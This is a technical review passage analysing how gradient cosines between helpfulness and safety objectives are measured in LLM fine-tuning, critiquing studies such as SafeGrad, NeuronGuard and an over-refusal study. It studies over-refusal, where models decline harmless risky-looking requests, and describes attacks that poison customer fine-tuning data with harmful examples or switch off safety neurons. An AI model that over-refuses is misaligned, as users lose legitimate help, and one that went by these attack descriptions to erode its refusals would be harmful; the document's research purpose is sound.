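The identity fails if each objective has its own output head, a final layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. Let $w_H$ and $w_S$ be the weights of the two heads, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the difference between the two responses' representations with respect to the shared parameters. The two margins then have gradients $J^\top w_H$ and $J^\top w_S$, which generally point in different directions. Their cosine on one pair is

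$$z_H z_S\,\frac{w_H^\top J J^\top w_S}{\|J^\top w_H\|\,\|J^\top w_S\|},$$

which can take any value from −1 to 1.

Suppose the helpfulness head has learned to reward detailed instructions and the safety head to penalise them by the same amount, so that $w_S = -w_H$. On a pair where the labels disagree, both losses then push the shared layers to represent more clearly how the two responses differ in level of detail, and the cosine between their gradients is +1. Because opposite labels no longer imply opposed gradients when the heads are separate, a two-head reward model may show much less conflict than a one-head model trained on the same labels. Separate heads don't remove the conflict from the later stage, in which one language model learns from both scores.

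### When the prompts differ

No pair in HH-RLHF has both labels, so $q$ can't be calculated, and the cosine depends on differences between the two sets of prompts as well as the difference in objective.

Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, tested how much shared data the comparison needs. In their setup, a shared network reads a molecule's structure, and separate heads predict properties such as toxicity. For each pair of properties, they compared the cosine of the gradients with the correlation between the properties' measured values. On SIDER, which records 27 groups of drug side effects for the same 1,427 compounds, the cosines tracked the correlations closely ($r = 0.94$). They then reduced the overlap, which is the number of compounds measured for both properties divided by the number measured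 for either. $r$ stayed above 0.65 when overlap was above 40%, but was under 0.25 and no longer statistically significant when overlap was below about 30%.

The 30% threshold is less reliable than it looks. Reducing the overlap also leaves fewer compounds for calculating the correlation between properties, which makes that correlation less stable. Zhang and Cheng attribute half of the decline to this instability. A separate dataset of drug effects on 21 kinases (a family of enzymes) had an average overlap of only about 20% but still gave $r = 0.67$, which they attribute to the wide range of overlaps in that dataset, from 5% to 60%. High overlap doesn't guarantee a high $r$ either. When they combined toxicity with measures of how the body processes a drug, using the same compounds throughout, $r$ was only 0.23 across the two domains.

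Gradients on disjoint samples can carry information about how two tasks are related, contrary to another claim by Zhang and Cheng. If a researcher randomly splits one helpfulness dataset in half, the halves share no examples, but their gradients estimate the same underlying gradient and will point in similar directions when the batches are large enough.

The 30% figure probably does not apply to language models, because it comes from a small network with separate heads and describes how well cosines rank hundreds of task pairs, whereas a safety study usually has only one pair. The warning about prompts still applies, and a researcher can check it on data with both labels, such as PKU-SafeRLHF, by dividing the prompts into harmful and ordinary ones and computing the helpfulness gradient on each group. If those two gradients oppose each other, a negative cosine between helpfulness on ordinary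 prompts and safety on harmful prompts may come more from the prompts than from the objectives.

The choice of safety prompts can change the measured conflict. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* computes its safety gradient from 500 harmful prompts and leaves out benign ones to isolate the gradient for refusing. But half of the 10,000 examples that the paper then uses for safety training are benign. A request to "kill" a frozen computer program, for example, should be answered, and a safety set with many requests like that would push less uniformly towards refusal. Its gradient could agree with a utility gradient that opposes the gradient from harmful prompts alone.

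### Which parameters count

A cosine over the whole network is a weighted sum of the cosines in its parts. If $n_{H,b}$ and $n_{S,b}$ are the lengths of the two gradients within part $b$, and $c_b$ is the cosine there, then

$$c = \sum_b \frac{n_{H,b}\,n_{S,b}}{n_H\,n_S}\,c_b .$$

The cosine between two gradients over a whole network depends most on the parts of the network where both gradients are long. In a two-layer network, for example, both gradients might have length 1 and a cosine of −0.8 in the first layer, and length 3 and a cosine of 0.3 in the second. The cosine for the whole network is then $(-0.8 + 2.7)/10 = 0.19$. A researcher who freezes the second layer and trains only the first will measure −0.8.

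*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* looks for such differences between attention heads in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. It covers only the query projections, the matrices that help determine which earlier words a head attends to, and leaves out the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. The utility gradient comes from 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each head, the paper multiplies the rescaled cosine $(1-c)/2$ by a sensitivity term,

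$$C = \frac{1-c}{2}\,\exp(\tilde H_{\text{gen}} - \tilde H_{\text{safe}}).$$

To get the two $\tilde H$ terms, it switches off one head at a time, records how much exam accuracy and the refusal rate change, and ranks the heads by each change. The score $C$ is high when a head's gradients oppose each other and the head matters more for exam answers than for refusals. Few heads scored high, and most of those were in the middle and later layers, roughly 10 to 25.

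The gradients on their own also varied between heads. The paper sorts Llama's heads by $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the gradient cosine, and divides them into quarters. The quarters average 0.63, 0.52, 0.45 and 0.33, which correspond to cosines of about −0.26, −0.04, 0.10 and 0.34. The average head was therefore close to neutral, although a quarter of the heads had clearly opposed gradients. In Qwen, the cosines had a narrower spread, from −0.14 to 0.18. Some of the spread would appear even if every head had the same true cosine, because sorting noisy estimates separates high ones from low ones.

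The map of heads also depends on the data used to score them. The paper fine-tuned each quarter of the heads separately, with the other heads frozen, and then tested the model's general abilities. With the combined score $C$ computed from MMLU, Llama kept the most ability when training changed the lowest-scoring quarter (an average of 61.3, against 56.0 for the highest-scoring quarter). With $C$ computed from 100 school maths problems instead, the lowest-scoring quarter gave 54.7 and the next one up gave 62.1. The paper attributes this to the sensitivity term, because switching off a single head rarely breaks a long chain of reasoning. Sample size may also matter. In Qwen, training the highest-scoring quarter gave 54.8 when $C$ was computed from 500 MMLU questions and 73.9 when it was computed from 100.

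Selecting individual parameters can change the value even more. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, restricting the cosine to the 1,000 most-changed parameters (TopK-Cosine) raised its average for high-gradient examples about fourfold, from 0.029 to 0.119. But the correlation between gradient length and cosine across examples was lower with the selected parameters (0.41) than with all of them (0.50). Because both correlations are with gradient length, neither shows that the cosine predicts how safe the model will be.

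The sign of TopK-Cosine depends on which component of the layer is measured. For the same group of high-gradient examples in Llama, it is 0.104 in the last layer's feed-forward block, −0.098 in its attention output projection and −0.008 over the whole layer. TopK-Cosine compares the gradient with the direction back to the pretrained weights, so a negative value isn't a conflict between two objectives. Training steps go against the gradient, so a positive value means that a plain step on that example moves the selected weights away from their pretrained values. The paper interprets its positive values as possible evidence of movement back towards the pretrained weights, which would be right only if the recorded gradients had the opposite sign.

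### Gradients through adapters

Many studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to save memory. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the full matrix, the gradients with respect to $B$ and $A$ are $GA^\top$ and $B^\top G$, up to a constant. $B$ usually starts at zero, so only $GA^\top$ is non-zero at the first step. The cosine between two objectives' adapter gradients at that step therefore depends on $A$ and on the part of each full gradient that lies in the row space of $A$.

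If a matrix has one output and two inputs, with gradients $G_H = (1, 2)$ and $G_S = (1, -2)$, the full cosine is −0.6. With $A = (1, 0)$, both adapter gradients equal 1 and their cosine is +1, while with $A = (0, 1)$ they are 2 and −2 and their cosine is −1. Real adapters have a higher rank and start from a random $A$, which usually keeps the adapter cosine closer to the full cosine, but $A$ then changes during training. The adapter's scale also matters. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it doubles the gradient for $A$ and halves the gradient for $B$, so $A$ counts for more in the total cosine.

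The cosine between adapter gradients is the right number for predicting what a plain gradient step on that adapter will do. It is a poor substitute for the full-parameter cosine, and it is unclear how much the two usually differ for helpfulness and safety.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning gradients

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given answer $y^*$, so its gradient comes from $\nabla\log\pi(y^*|x)$. These answers share many features that have little to do with the task, such as layout, tone and step-by-step working. If the model does not yet write that way, the gradients for maths and coding will both push it to do so, and this shared push can dominate the cosine between them.

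Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, analyse why reinforcement learning behaves differently. They use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt. The advantage $A_k$ of answer $k$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages add up to zero. Let $S_k = \nabla\log\pi(y_k|x)$, and let $\bar S$ be its average over the group. Then

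$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k\,(S_k - \bar S),$$

because $\sum_k A_k \bar S = 0$. Anything that all the answers to a prompt have in common drops out of the gradient.

To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with LoRA on maths, science, coding and logic. The cosines between tasks were around 0.1 for supervised training and around 0.001 for reinforcement learning. However, these cosines compare the vectors $S$ before they are multiplied by advantages, so the cancellation in the formula cannot explain the gap. The source of the answers is a more likely explanation. When a model samples answers from its own distribution, $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over all possible answers because their probabilities sum to one, but this does not generally hold for answers from another model. Zhu and colleagues also used different training datasets for the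 two methods in maths and coding, which could account for part of the gap.

Their main theorem bounds the average *inner product* between two tasks' gradients. For supervised learning, the bound depends on the full length of $\nabla\log\pi$ for the given answers, while for reinforcement learning it depends only on the variation of $S_k$ within a group, which was small in their measurements. But short gradients have a small inner product at any angle, so a tighter bound does not by itself imply a smaller cosine. Noisy gradients also tend to have cosines near zero, whatever the true relation between the tasks, and a cosine near zero means less agreement as well as less conflict.

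Near-zero cosines between maths and coding say little about helpfulness and safety when both rewards score the *same* responses, as they do in Fang and colleagues' experiments. The two gradients are then different weighted sums of the same vectors $S_k$. If those vectors differ from a common part by equally long components at right angles to each other, the cosine for one prompt is

$$c = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k^H A_k^S ,$$

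which is the correlation between the two rewards within the group. With only two responses per prompt, this correlation can only be +1 or −1, and the result matches the one for preference pairs. Reinforcement learning therefore gives no protection against conflict if the more helpful responses to a prompt are usually the less safe ones.

### What the preference loss adds back

DPO also subtracts the gradient of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, which removes much of what the two gradients have in common. Even responses that give opposite answers can have similar gradients if most of their words are the same. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to label the sentiment of short statements. When the two responses were a single word each, "Positive" and "Negative", the cosine between their gradients soon became negative. When both responses continued with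 the same words ("sentiment based on my judgement"), the cosine was positive, and it rose as the shared ending got longer.

Some preference losses, including CPO and SLiC-HF, add a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. This brings the common part back and breaks the $1-2q$ identity. Suppose the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities are equally long with cosine $\rho$, the margin is zero, and the extra term makes the chosen response count $k$ times as much as the rejected one. If the helpfulness and safety labels disagree, the cosine between the two loss gradients is

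$$c = \frac{(1+k^2)\rho - 2k}{(1+k^2) - 2k\rho} .$$

For DPO, $k = 1$ and the cosine is −1. With $k = 2$, the cosine is −0.5 when $\rho = 0.5$ and +0.36 when $\rho = 0.9$. The positive value makes two objectives that disagree about every pair look as if they agree, because both losses raise the probability of the words that the two responses share.

### Response length

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, the examples with the largest gradients had an average gradient magnitude of 16.8 and answers averaging 11.5 tokens (words or parts of words). The examples with the smallest gradients had an average magnitude of 1.35 and answers averaging 202 tokens. The short answers were also harder for the model to predict, with a loss per token about three times as high. Even without this difference, averaging over tokens would produce a similar pattern, because gradients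 from many different tokens partly cancel.

Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so it tends to give long responses larger gradients. Suppose a batch has two preference pairs whose gradients are at right angles. The two objectives' labels agree on a pair of 20-token responses and disagree on a pair of 180-token responses. If every token contributes an unrelated gradient of equal size, the long pair's summed gradient is three times the length of the short pair's, since $\sqrt{9} = 3$. The batch cosine is then $(1-9)/(1+9) = -0.8$. Dividing each log-probability by its response's length makes the long pair's gradient a third as long as the short pair's, and the cosine becomes +0.8. Refusals are often shorter than full answers, so length normalization could easily affect the cosine measured on safety data.

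### The step Adam takes

A plain cosine gives most weight to parameters with large gradients, but Adam's scaling evens out much of that difference. In the two-layer network from earlier, suppose Adam divides updates in the second layer by three times as much as in the first. There are now three cosines that a paper could report. The raw gradients still have a cosine of 0.19. If the researcher rescales both gradients the way Adam does and then compares them, the value is −0.25. The effect of a helpfulness step on the safety loss depends on neither of these, because Adam rescales the helpfulness step but not the safety gradient. That inner product, $g_S^\top M^{-1} g_H$ with $M$ as Adam's scaling, is $-0.8 + 2.7/3 = 0.1$, so the step slightly lowers the safety loss. (The matching cosine, with lengths measured under the same scaling, is 0.025.)

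For its cosine to be comparable with another's, a paper needs to state:

- whether the two objectives share prompts and response pairs, how often their labels disagree on shared pairs, and whether the safety data includes benign prompts;
- whether one score serves both objectives or each has its own head;
- which parameters the gradients cover, including the rank of any adapter and the rule for selecting parameters;
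- the exact loss, including any extra term on the chosen response, how it handles length, and whether the model being trained wrote the responses;
- the training step and batch size, with a same-objective baseline at that batch size;
- whether the cosine compares raw gradients or gradients that the optimiser has rescaled.

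## What has been measured when safety and helpfulness are trained together?

Most published gradient cosines involving safety compare refusing harmful requests with a task such as classifying film reviews, solving maths problems or even answering harmful requests, rather than with helpfulness. Fang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because their two rewards score the same responses to the same prompts. They found that the helpfulness and safety gradients mostly agreed.

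### Two rewards on the same responses

Fang and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 100 steps on prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The model wrote four responses to each prompt. One model built on Qwen2.5-7B scored each response for helpfulness (the paper's "Useful" score), and another scored it for harmlessness. The method divides both rewards' advantages by one shared scale. The loss had no term to keep the model close to its starting point.

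When the cosine between the two gradients is negative, the paper's method, ORPG, projects both as PCGrad does. Otherwise, a step called compatible coordination turns the summed gradient slightly towards what it would be if the two gradients were closer in length, without changing its length. For example, with a cosine of 0.6 and one gradient four times as long as the other, the ratio between their contributions falls from 4 to about 3.5. The paper compares the full method with versions that lack one or both steps.

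| Version | Cosine, steps 1–33 | Cosine, steps 34–66 | Cosine, steps 67–100 | Conflict rate, steps 67–100 | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.661 | 0.584 | 0.265 | 19.1% | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| Without compatible coordination | 0.690 | 0.616 | 0.522 | 0% | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Without conflict resolution | 0.661 | 0.576 | 0.398 | 12.5% | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Without either (plain sum) | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.523 | 0% | 5.193 | 6.695 |

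The Useful and Harmless scores are averages over three evaluation sets. No version had a conflict in the first 66 steps. Over the whole run, the full method applied its projection in 6.5% of updates, or about 26 of 400.

The two versions with some conflict also had the best scores. During the last 20 steps, the full method's average training reward was 1.52 for helpfulness and 2.01 for harmlessness, compared with 1.15 and 1.74 for the plain sum. One plausible explanation is that compatible coordination helped the model use up the changes that raise both rewards, so that more of the remaining changes that raised one reward lowered the other. If so, the conflict resulted from progress, and the low conflict rate under the plain sum may only mean that the model had improved less.

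Late in training, the typical size of the helpfulness advantages also rose from about 0.49 to 0.86 with the full method, but stayed near 0.5 with the plain sum. Fang and colleagues interpret the rise as a stronger learning signal for helpfulness. It could also come from the scaling, because the advantages for both rewards are divided by the spread of the rewards' sum, which shrinks when responses that score well on one reward score badly on the other. If both rewards vary equally, each has a typical advantage size of 0.5 when they agree perfectly and 0.71 when they are unrelated. A value of 0.86 therefore means either that the rewards had started to disagree or that harmlessness scores varied less than helpfulness scores.

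The table also shows how much scores can differ by chance. Without compatible coordination, there were no conflicts to project, so conflict resolution used the same update rule as the plain sum. The two versions still differ by 0.019 on Useful and 0.015 on Harmless. Adding conflict resolution to compatible coordination gains 0.026 and 0.045, which is not much more. Adding compatible coordination to conflict resolution gains about 0.38 and 0.19, so that effect is much less likely to be due to chance.

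However, Fang and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.0004 on Useful across three runs of the full method, which would make even 0.026 a clear gain. Such small spreads are surprising. On the 512 Alpaca evaluation prompts, the full method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs. If each run sampled one response per prompt, different responses to the same prompt would have to score within roughly 0.05 of each other to produce so little variation.

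Even if the gain is real, it is smaller than the effect of tuning. Halving the strength of compatible coordination lowers Useful by 0.108 and Harmless by 0.097, more than removing conflict resolution does. Conflict-averse gradient descent, which protects the objective that improves least, scored 5.183 on Useful and 6.626 on Harmless, slightly below the plain sum, which is unsurprising in a run with so little conflict. All these scores come from the same two models that supplied the training rewards, so some of the gains may reflect quirks of those models rather than better answers.

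### Do benign prompts explain the agreement?

They probably explain much of it. As shown earlier, the cosine for one prompt is roughly the correlation between the two rewards within the group. If a model asked for healthy eating tips writes one clear answer and three muddled ones, the clear one may well score highest on both rewards. The scores diverge on requests like the gas recipe, which are rare in a set of general instructions.

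A made-up batch shows how little those few requests would matter. Suppose the two rewards have a correlation of 0.7 on 97% of the prompts and −0.7 on the other 3%, which are harmful. If every prompt contributes an equally long gradient at right angles to the others, the batch cosine is

$$0.97 \times 0.7 - 0.03 \times 0.7 \approx 0.66 .$$

Even if the advantages on the harmful prompts are three times as large, the cosine is still 0.40. A cosine of 0.66 on Alpaca can therefore occur with strong conflict on every harmful prompt in the set.

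The evaluation scores offer some support for this explanation. On Alpaca, the full method scored 0.61 higher on Useful and 0.81 higher on Harmless than GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding the advantages. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where many prompts are harmful, the gains were only 0.14 and 0.03. But the trained models all scored between 6.93 and 6.98 for harmlessness on this dataset, so there may have been little room to improve. On HH-RLHF, which also contains harmful requests, the gains were 0.50 and 0.56.

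The cosine fell from 0.66 to 0.27 as the model and its responses changed. The prompts came from the same set throughout, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the fall. A direct test would be to compute both gradients on PKU-SafeRLHF for copies of the model saved at several points in training, with harmful and ordinary prompts kept separate. Fang and colleagues used that dataset only to evaluate the finished models.

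### Harmful examples in the user's data

*SafeGrad: Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. A malicious customer can slip harmful examples into that data, so the company adds its own safety loss. The default setup uses Gemma-3-4B-IT, 1,000 examples from the customer and 100 safety examples from the company. The customer's clean examples come from SST2, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Training changes only a rank-8 LoRA adapter, with a batch size of 10.

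Between the two extremes already given, the cosine fell steadily as the harmful share of the customer's data rose:

| Harmful share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

This experiment varies the content of the data, so it measures opposition to harmful examples rather than to helpfulness as such. When all the examples are harmful, one loss falls when the model answers harmful requests and the other falls when it declines them. The harmful examples and the safety examples also come from the same source, an extended version of BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions with answers. Opposition between the two gradients is therefore expected, but it is surprisingly weak, with a cosine of only −0.16.

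The values in between add little. Suppose clean and harmful examples each contribute a fixed gradient, that these are equally long and at right angles, and that their cosines with the safety gradient are 0.02 and −0.16. A mixture with a harmful share $h$ then has a cosine of

$$c(h) = \frac{0.02\,(1-h) - 0.16\,h}{\sqrt{(1-h)^2 + h^2}},$$

which gives −0.03, −0.10 and −0.15 at shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. These are close to the measured values, so a changing mixture of two kinds of data is enough to produce the trend.

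That leaves the 0.02 on clean data as the only value that bears on helpfulness, and labelling film reviews is a very narrow kind of help. Yi and colleagues do not state how many batches or which training steps they used for each value, information needed to judge whether a cosine this small exceeds chance. An experiment on helpfulness would keep the harmful prompts and replace the harmful answers with safe, helpful ones, such as an explanation of which household cleaners must never be mixed.

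The choice of safety loss also affects the sign. Yi and colleagues tested two. One trains the model to reproduce written refusals. The other penalises the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the original model's output and the current model's output on harmful prompts. They do not state which one produced the cosines in the table. The KL loss has a gradient of exactly zero at the start, because the model has not moved yet. After a small move $\Delta$, its gradient is approximately $F\Delta$, where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) measures how sensitive those outputs are to movement in each direction. If the customer's data caused most of the move, then $\Delta \approx -\eta G$, with $G$ the sum of the customer's gradients so far, and

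$$g_U^\top g_S \approx -\eta\, g_U^\top F G .$$

Since $u^\top F u$ is never negative, this inner product is negative whenever the customer's current gradient resembles earlier customer gradients in the directions that $F$ weights most. The KL loss therefore opposes almost any sustained change in how the model answers harmful prompts, including one that makes its refusals more useful. Yi and colleagues report that the cosine stayed negative throughout a run with 25% harmful data, as we would expect if they used the KL loss in that run.

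In *SafeGrad*'s behavioural tests with 20% harmful data, mixing safety examples into the training set left 32.7% of responses to harmful prompts unsafe. Gradient projection reduced this to 11.7% with the refusal loss and 4.4% with the KL loss. Only 100 of the 1,100 examples in the mixed set are safety examples, whereas *SafeGrad* adds a separate safety gradient at full weight in every step, so the drop from 32.7% to 11.7% can't be attributed to projection alone.

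### Harmless tasks and refusal

Safety gradients can oppose task gradients even when the task data contains no harmful examples. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST2 without harmful examples and report a negative inner product "in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps". They plot the cosine at each step but give no conflict rate. Their result looks quite different from the near-zero cosine that Yi and colleagues found for the same task, but the model, adapter (rank 32), number of examples (2,000) and safety loss also differ.

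The safety loss is the most likely reason for the difference. Its first term trains the model to give a standard refusal to harmful prompts, its second trains the model to give the same refusal while the neurons that best identify harmful prompts are switched off, and its third keeps the two outputs similar. None of the terms includes a harmless prompt, so the model can lower this loss by refusing everything. A standard refusal also starts with words such as "I'm sorry", while an SST2 answer starts with a sentiment label. The measured conflict may therefore be largely about how an answer should begin. Adding a few harmless prompts to the safety loss would test this.

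Gao and colleagues also trained a version that adds the two gradients without projection. Its accuracy on SST2, a two-class task, was 59%, not far above guessing, compared with 92% with projection. Safety was also worse. An attack that switches off safety-related neurons succeeded 80% of the time without projection and 4% of the time with it. Conflict in direction alone cannot explain both results, because a small step along the summed gradient cannot raise both losses. Projection also changes little when the conflict is mild. If two gradients are equally long and have a cosine of −0.1, the part removed from one is a tenth of its length. A very long safety gradient, or steps too large for the first-order estimate, could account for the results, but the paper reports neither the gradient lengths nor the change in each loss after a step.

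Projecting both gradients, as PCGrad does, gave an accuracy of 66%, 26 points below the full method, which projects only one of the two, chosen at random. When the conflict is mild and the gradients have similar lengths, these two rules produce almost the same update, so the gap is another reason to suspect that something other than gradient direction affected the result.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* compares safety gradients with gradients from three kinds of training data, again on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine was strongly negative for 100 harmful question-answer pairs. For school maths and database code it fluctuated around zero, although one passage of the paper describes it as mostly negative. Five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of malicious instructions that the model followed from 1.5% to 7.6% with maths, 28.5% with code and 95.5%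 with the harmful pairs. Harmless data can therefore weaken refusals, but the paper gives no average cosines, so we cannot tell whether code opposed the safety gradient more than maths did.

The paper's method protects a very narrow kind of safety. It computes the safety gradient from a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the model declines. To justify this, the paper shows that the main directions of a one-example safety gradient overlap by more than 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with those from a full batch. It also shows that safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions. In Llama, the ten strongest hold 85% of the safety gradient's squared length, compared with 45% for the maths gradient and 35% for the code gradient.

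Some of that contrast may come from the length of the answers. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token,

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top ,$$

where $x_t$ is the input to the matrix at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Each term covers a single direction, so a twenty-token exchange can cover at most twenty. Refusals are short and repeat the same phrases, while worked maths solutions are long and varied. Comparing refusals with equally short and repetitive harmless answers would show whether the concentration has anything to do with safety.

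When a task gradient opposes the safety gradient, the method removes the part of the task gradient that lies in the safety gradient's main directions. It leaves task gradients that agree with the safety gradient unchanged. Over many steps, this should push the model towards refusal. The results are consistent with this, as fine-tuning Mistral-7B on maths with this method reduced the share of malicious instructions it followed from 23.6% to 1.8%. A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones, so the method should also be tested on harmless requests that look dangerous.

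### Requests that only look harmful

*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request, such as the earlier one to "kill" a frozen program, because it resembles a harmful one. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied why safety training can cause over-refusal even when the training data has the right answers. Their 500 training examples paired 200 harmful requests with refusals, and paired 200 plainly harmless requests and 100 risky-looking but harmless ones with helpful answers. They compared the gradients of individual examples during safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

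The harmful examples had gradients similar to one another. Gradients from plainly harmless requests had little similarity to those from the harmful examples, while gradients from risky-looking requests were substantially more similar to them. For each risky-looking request, Chen and colleagues also computed the gradient that a refusal would have produced, although training never used it. The harmful examples' gradients were more similar to this refusal gradient than to the gradient for the helpful answer.

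This comparison includes a control that the *SafeGrad* experiment lacks, because it keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the answer. It also predicts what a safety step does to the model's choice between the two answers. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the harmful examples, $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for refusing a risky-looking request, and $g_{\text{help}}$ the gradient for helping. A small step along $-\bar g$ changes the log-probability of the refusal, relative to that of the helpful answer, by

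$$\eta\,(g_{\text{ref}} - g_{\text{help}})^\top \bar g .$$

If the inner products are 0.5 for the refusal and 0.2 for the helpful answer, the step makes both answers more likely. The cosine between the harmful examples' gradient and the helpful answer's gradient is positive, so the conflict rate would not count this step. But the refusal gains $0.3\eta$ more than the helpful answer, so repeated steps of this kind could produce over-refusal without any gradient conflict under the usual definition.

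The wording of refusals could account for part of the similarity. Most refusals use similar phrases, and Yuan and colleagues showed with GPT-2 that shared words alone can make the gradients of opposite answers similar. Researchers could separate the effect of shared phrasing from that of a shared tendency to refuse by comparing the harmful examples with refusals in unusual wording and with helpful answers that open with an apology.

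Chen and colleagues built a training method on this result. It finds the ten main directions of the harmful examples' gradients and removes the components along those directions from the gradients of risky-looking requests. Unlike PCGrad, which removes only opposing components, this projection also removes components that agree. An additional loss separates the model's internal representations of harmful requests from those of risky-looking ones. The method trains LoRA adapters only in layers 12 to 22 of 32.

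In the comparison below, compliance is the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered, averaged over five benchmarks. The safety score covers four sets of harmful requests. GPT-5.1 judged the responses. DCR and ACTOR are other training methods, while SCANS and Surgical intervene on the model's internal representations.

| Method | Compliance (%) | Safety score (%) |
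|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9 | 99.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.5 | 97.9 |
| SCANS | 82.2 | 96.3 |
| Surgical | 84.0 | 97.7 |
| DCR | 86.3 | 96.5 |
| ACTOR | 88.4 | 97.7 |
| Gradient projection only | 87.4 | 98.1 |
| Representation loss only | 86.3 | 98.5 |
| Projection and representation loss | 90.9 | 98.6 |

The combined method has the highest compliance, and its safety score is the closest to the original model's. But ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers accounts for about 24 of the 29 points gained in compliance. Projection alone adds another 1.9 points on this model, 2.9 on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 6.8 on Gemma-7B-it. The similarity between gradients may well contribute to over-refusal, but these results suggest that having too few examples of risky-looking requests answered correctly matters more, at least for the Llama models. All three models are old by 2026 standards.

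### Differences between trained weights

Another way to compare helpfulness and harmlessness uses trained weights instead of gradients. A *preference vector* is the difference between the weights of two models, one trained on an objective's preference pairs and the other on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A positive cosine between a helpfulness vector and a harmlessness vector is weak evidence against gradient conflict, because a difference of trained weights is not a gradient.

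The two coincide only at the very start. When DPO training begins, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero and swapping the labels exactly reverses the gradient. After one plain gradient step on each version of the data, the preference vector is $-2\eta g(\theta_0)$, and the cosine between two such vectors equals the cosine between the gradients. From then on, each run moves by

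$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t M_t^{-1} g(\theta_t),$$

where $M_t$ is the optimiser's scaling. Every term uses a gradient from a different point, and the helpfulness and harmlessness runs pass through different points, so the vectors never compare the two objectives at one setting of the parameters after the start.

A two-parameter example shows that the signs can differ. Take the losses

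$$L_H = \tfrac12(\theta_1-2)^2 + 5(\theta_2-1)^2, \qquad L_S = \tfrac12(\theta_1-2)^2 + 5(\theta_2+1)^2,$$

and start both runs at the origin. The gradients there are $(-2,-10)$ and $(-2,10)$, with a cosine of −0.92. Training on each loss alone ends at $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, so the two total movements have a cosine of 0.6. If training on the swapped labels ends at the mirror-image points, the preference vectors are twice as long and have the same cosine. The objectives disagree about the steep second parameter, which dominates the gradient at first but needs only a short move. They agree about the first parameter, where the slope is gentle and the move is longer.

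A positive cosine between preference vectors can be useful to someone who plans to combine separately trained models by adding their weight changes, but it does not show whether helpfulness and safety would have conflicted at any step of joint training.

### The measured values

Only two of the five gradient studies, Fang et al. and Yi et al., give their cosines as numbers in the text. The other three describe plotted values in words, so their entries can be compared only by sign.

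| Study | Model and trained parameters | What it compares | Result | Missing control or detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, full method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all parameters | Helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on Alpaca prompts | Cosine 0.661, 0.584, then 0.265; conflict at 6.5% of updates | Separate values for harmful prompts; same-objective baseline |
| Fang and colleagues, plain sum | Same | Same | Cosine 0.692, 0.619, then 0.523; no conflict | Same |
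| Yi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-IT by default, LoRA rank 8 | Customer's data and a safety loss | Cosine 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 at 25% harmful, −0.16 at 100% | Helpful, safe answers to the harmful prompts; steps and number of batches |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA rank 32 | Film-review sentiment and a refusal loss | Negative in "a large fraction" of steps | Conflict rate; harmless prompts in the safety loss; gradient lengths |
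| *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Safety examples and harmful, maths or code data | Strongly negative for harmful data; around zero and often negative for maths and code | Average cosines; harmless answers as short as the refusals |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, LoRA rank 16 in layers 12–22 | Harmful requests and risky-looking harmless ones | Harmful gradients closer to refusing than to helping | Values in the text; refusals in varied wording |

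## Can one objective dominate without opposing the other?

One objective can dominate without opposing the other when its gradient is much longer. If two gradients are at right angles, they do not oppose each other, but their sum points mostly along the longer one. For example, if the helpfulness gradient is ten times as long as the safety gradient and their cosine is zero, the sum has a cosine of 0.995 with the helpfulness gradient and only 0.10 with the safety gradient.

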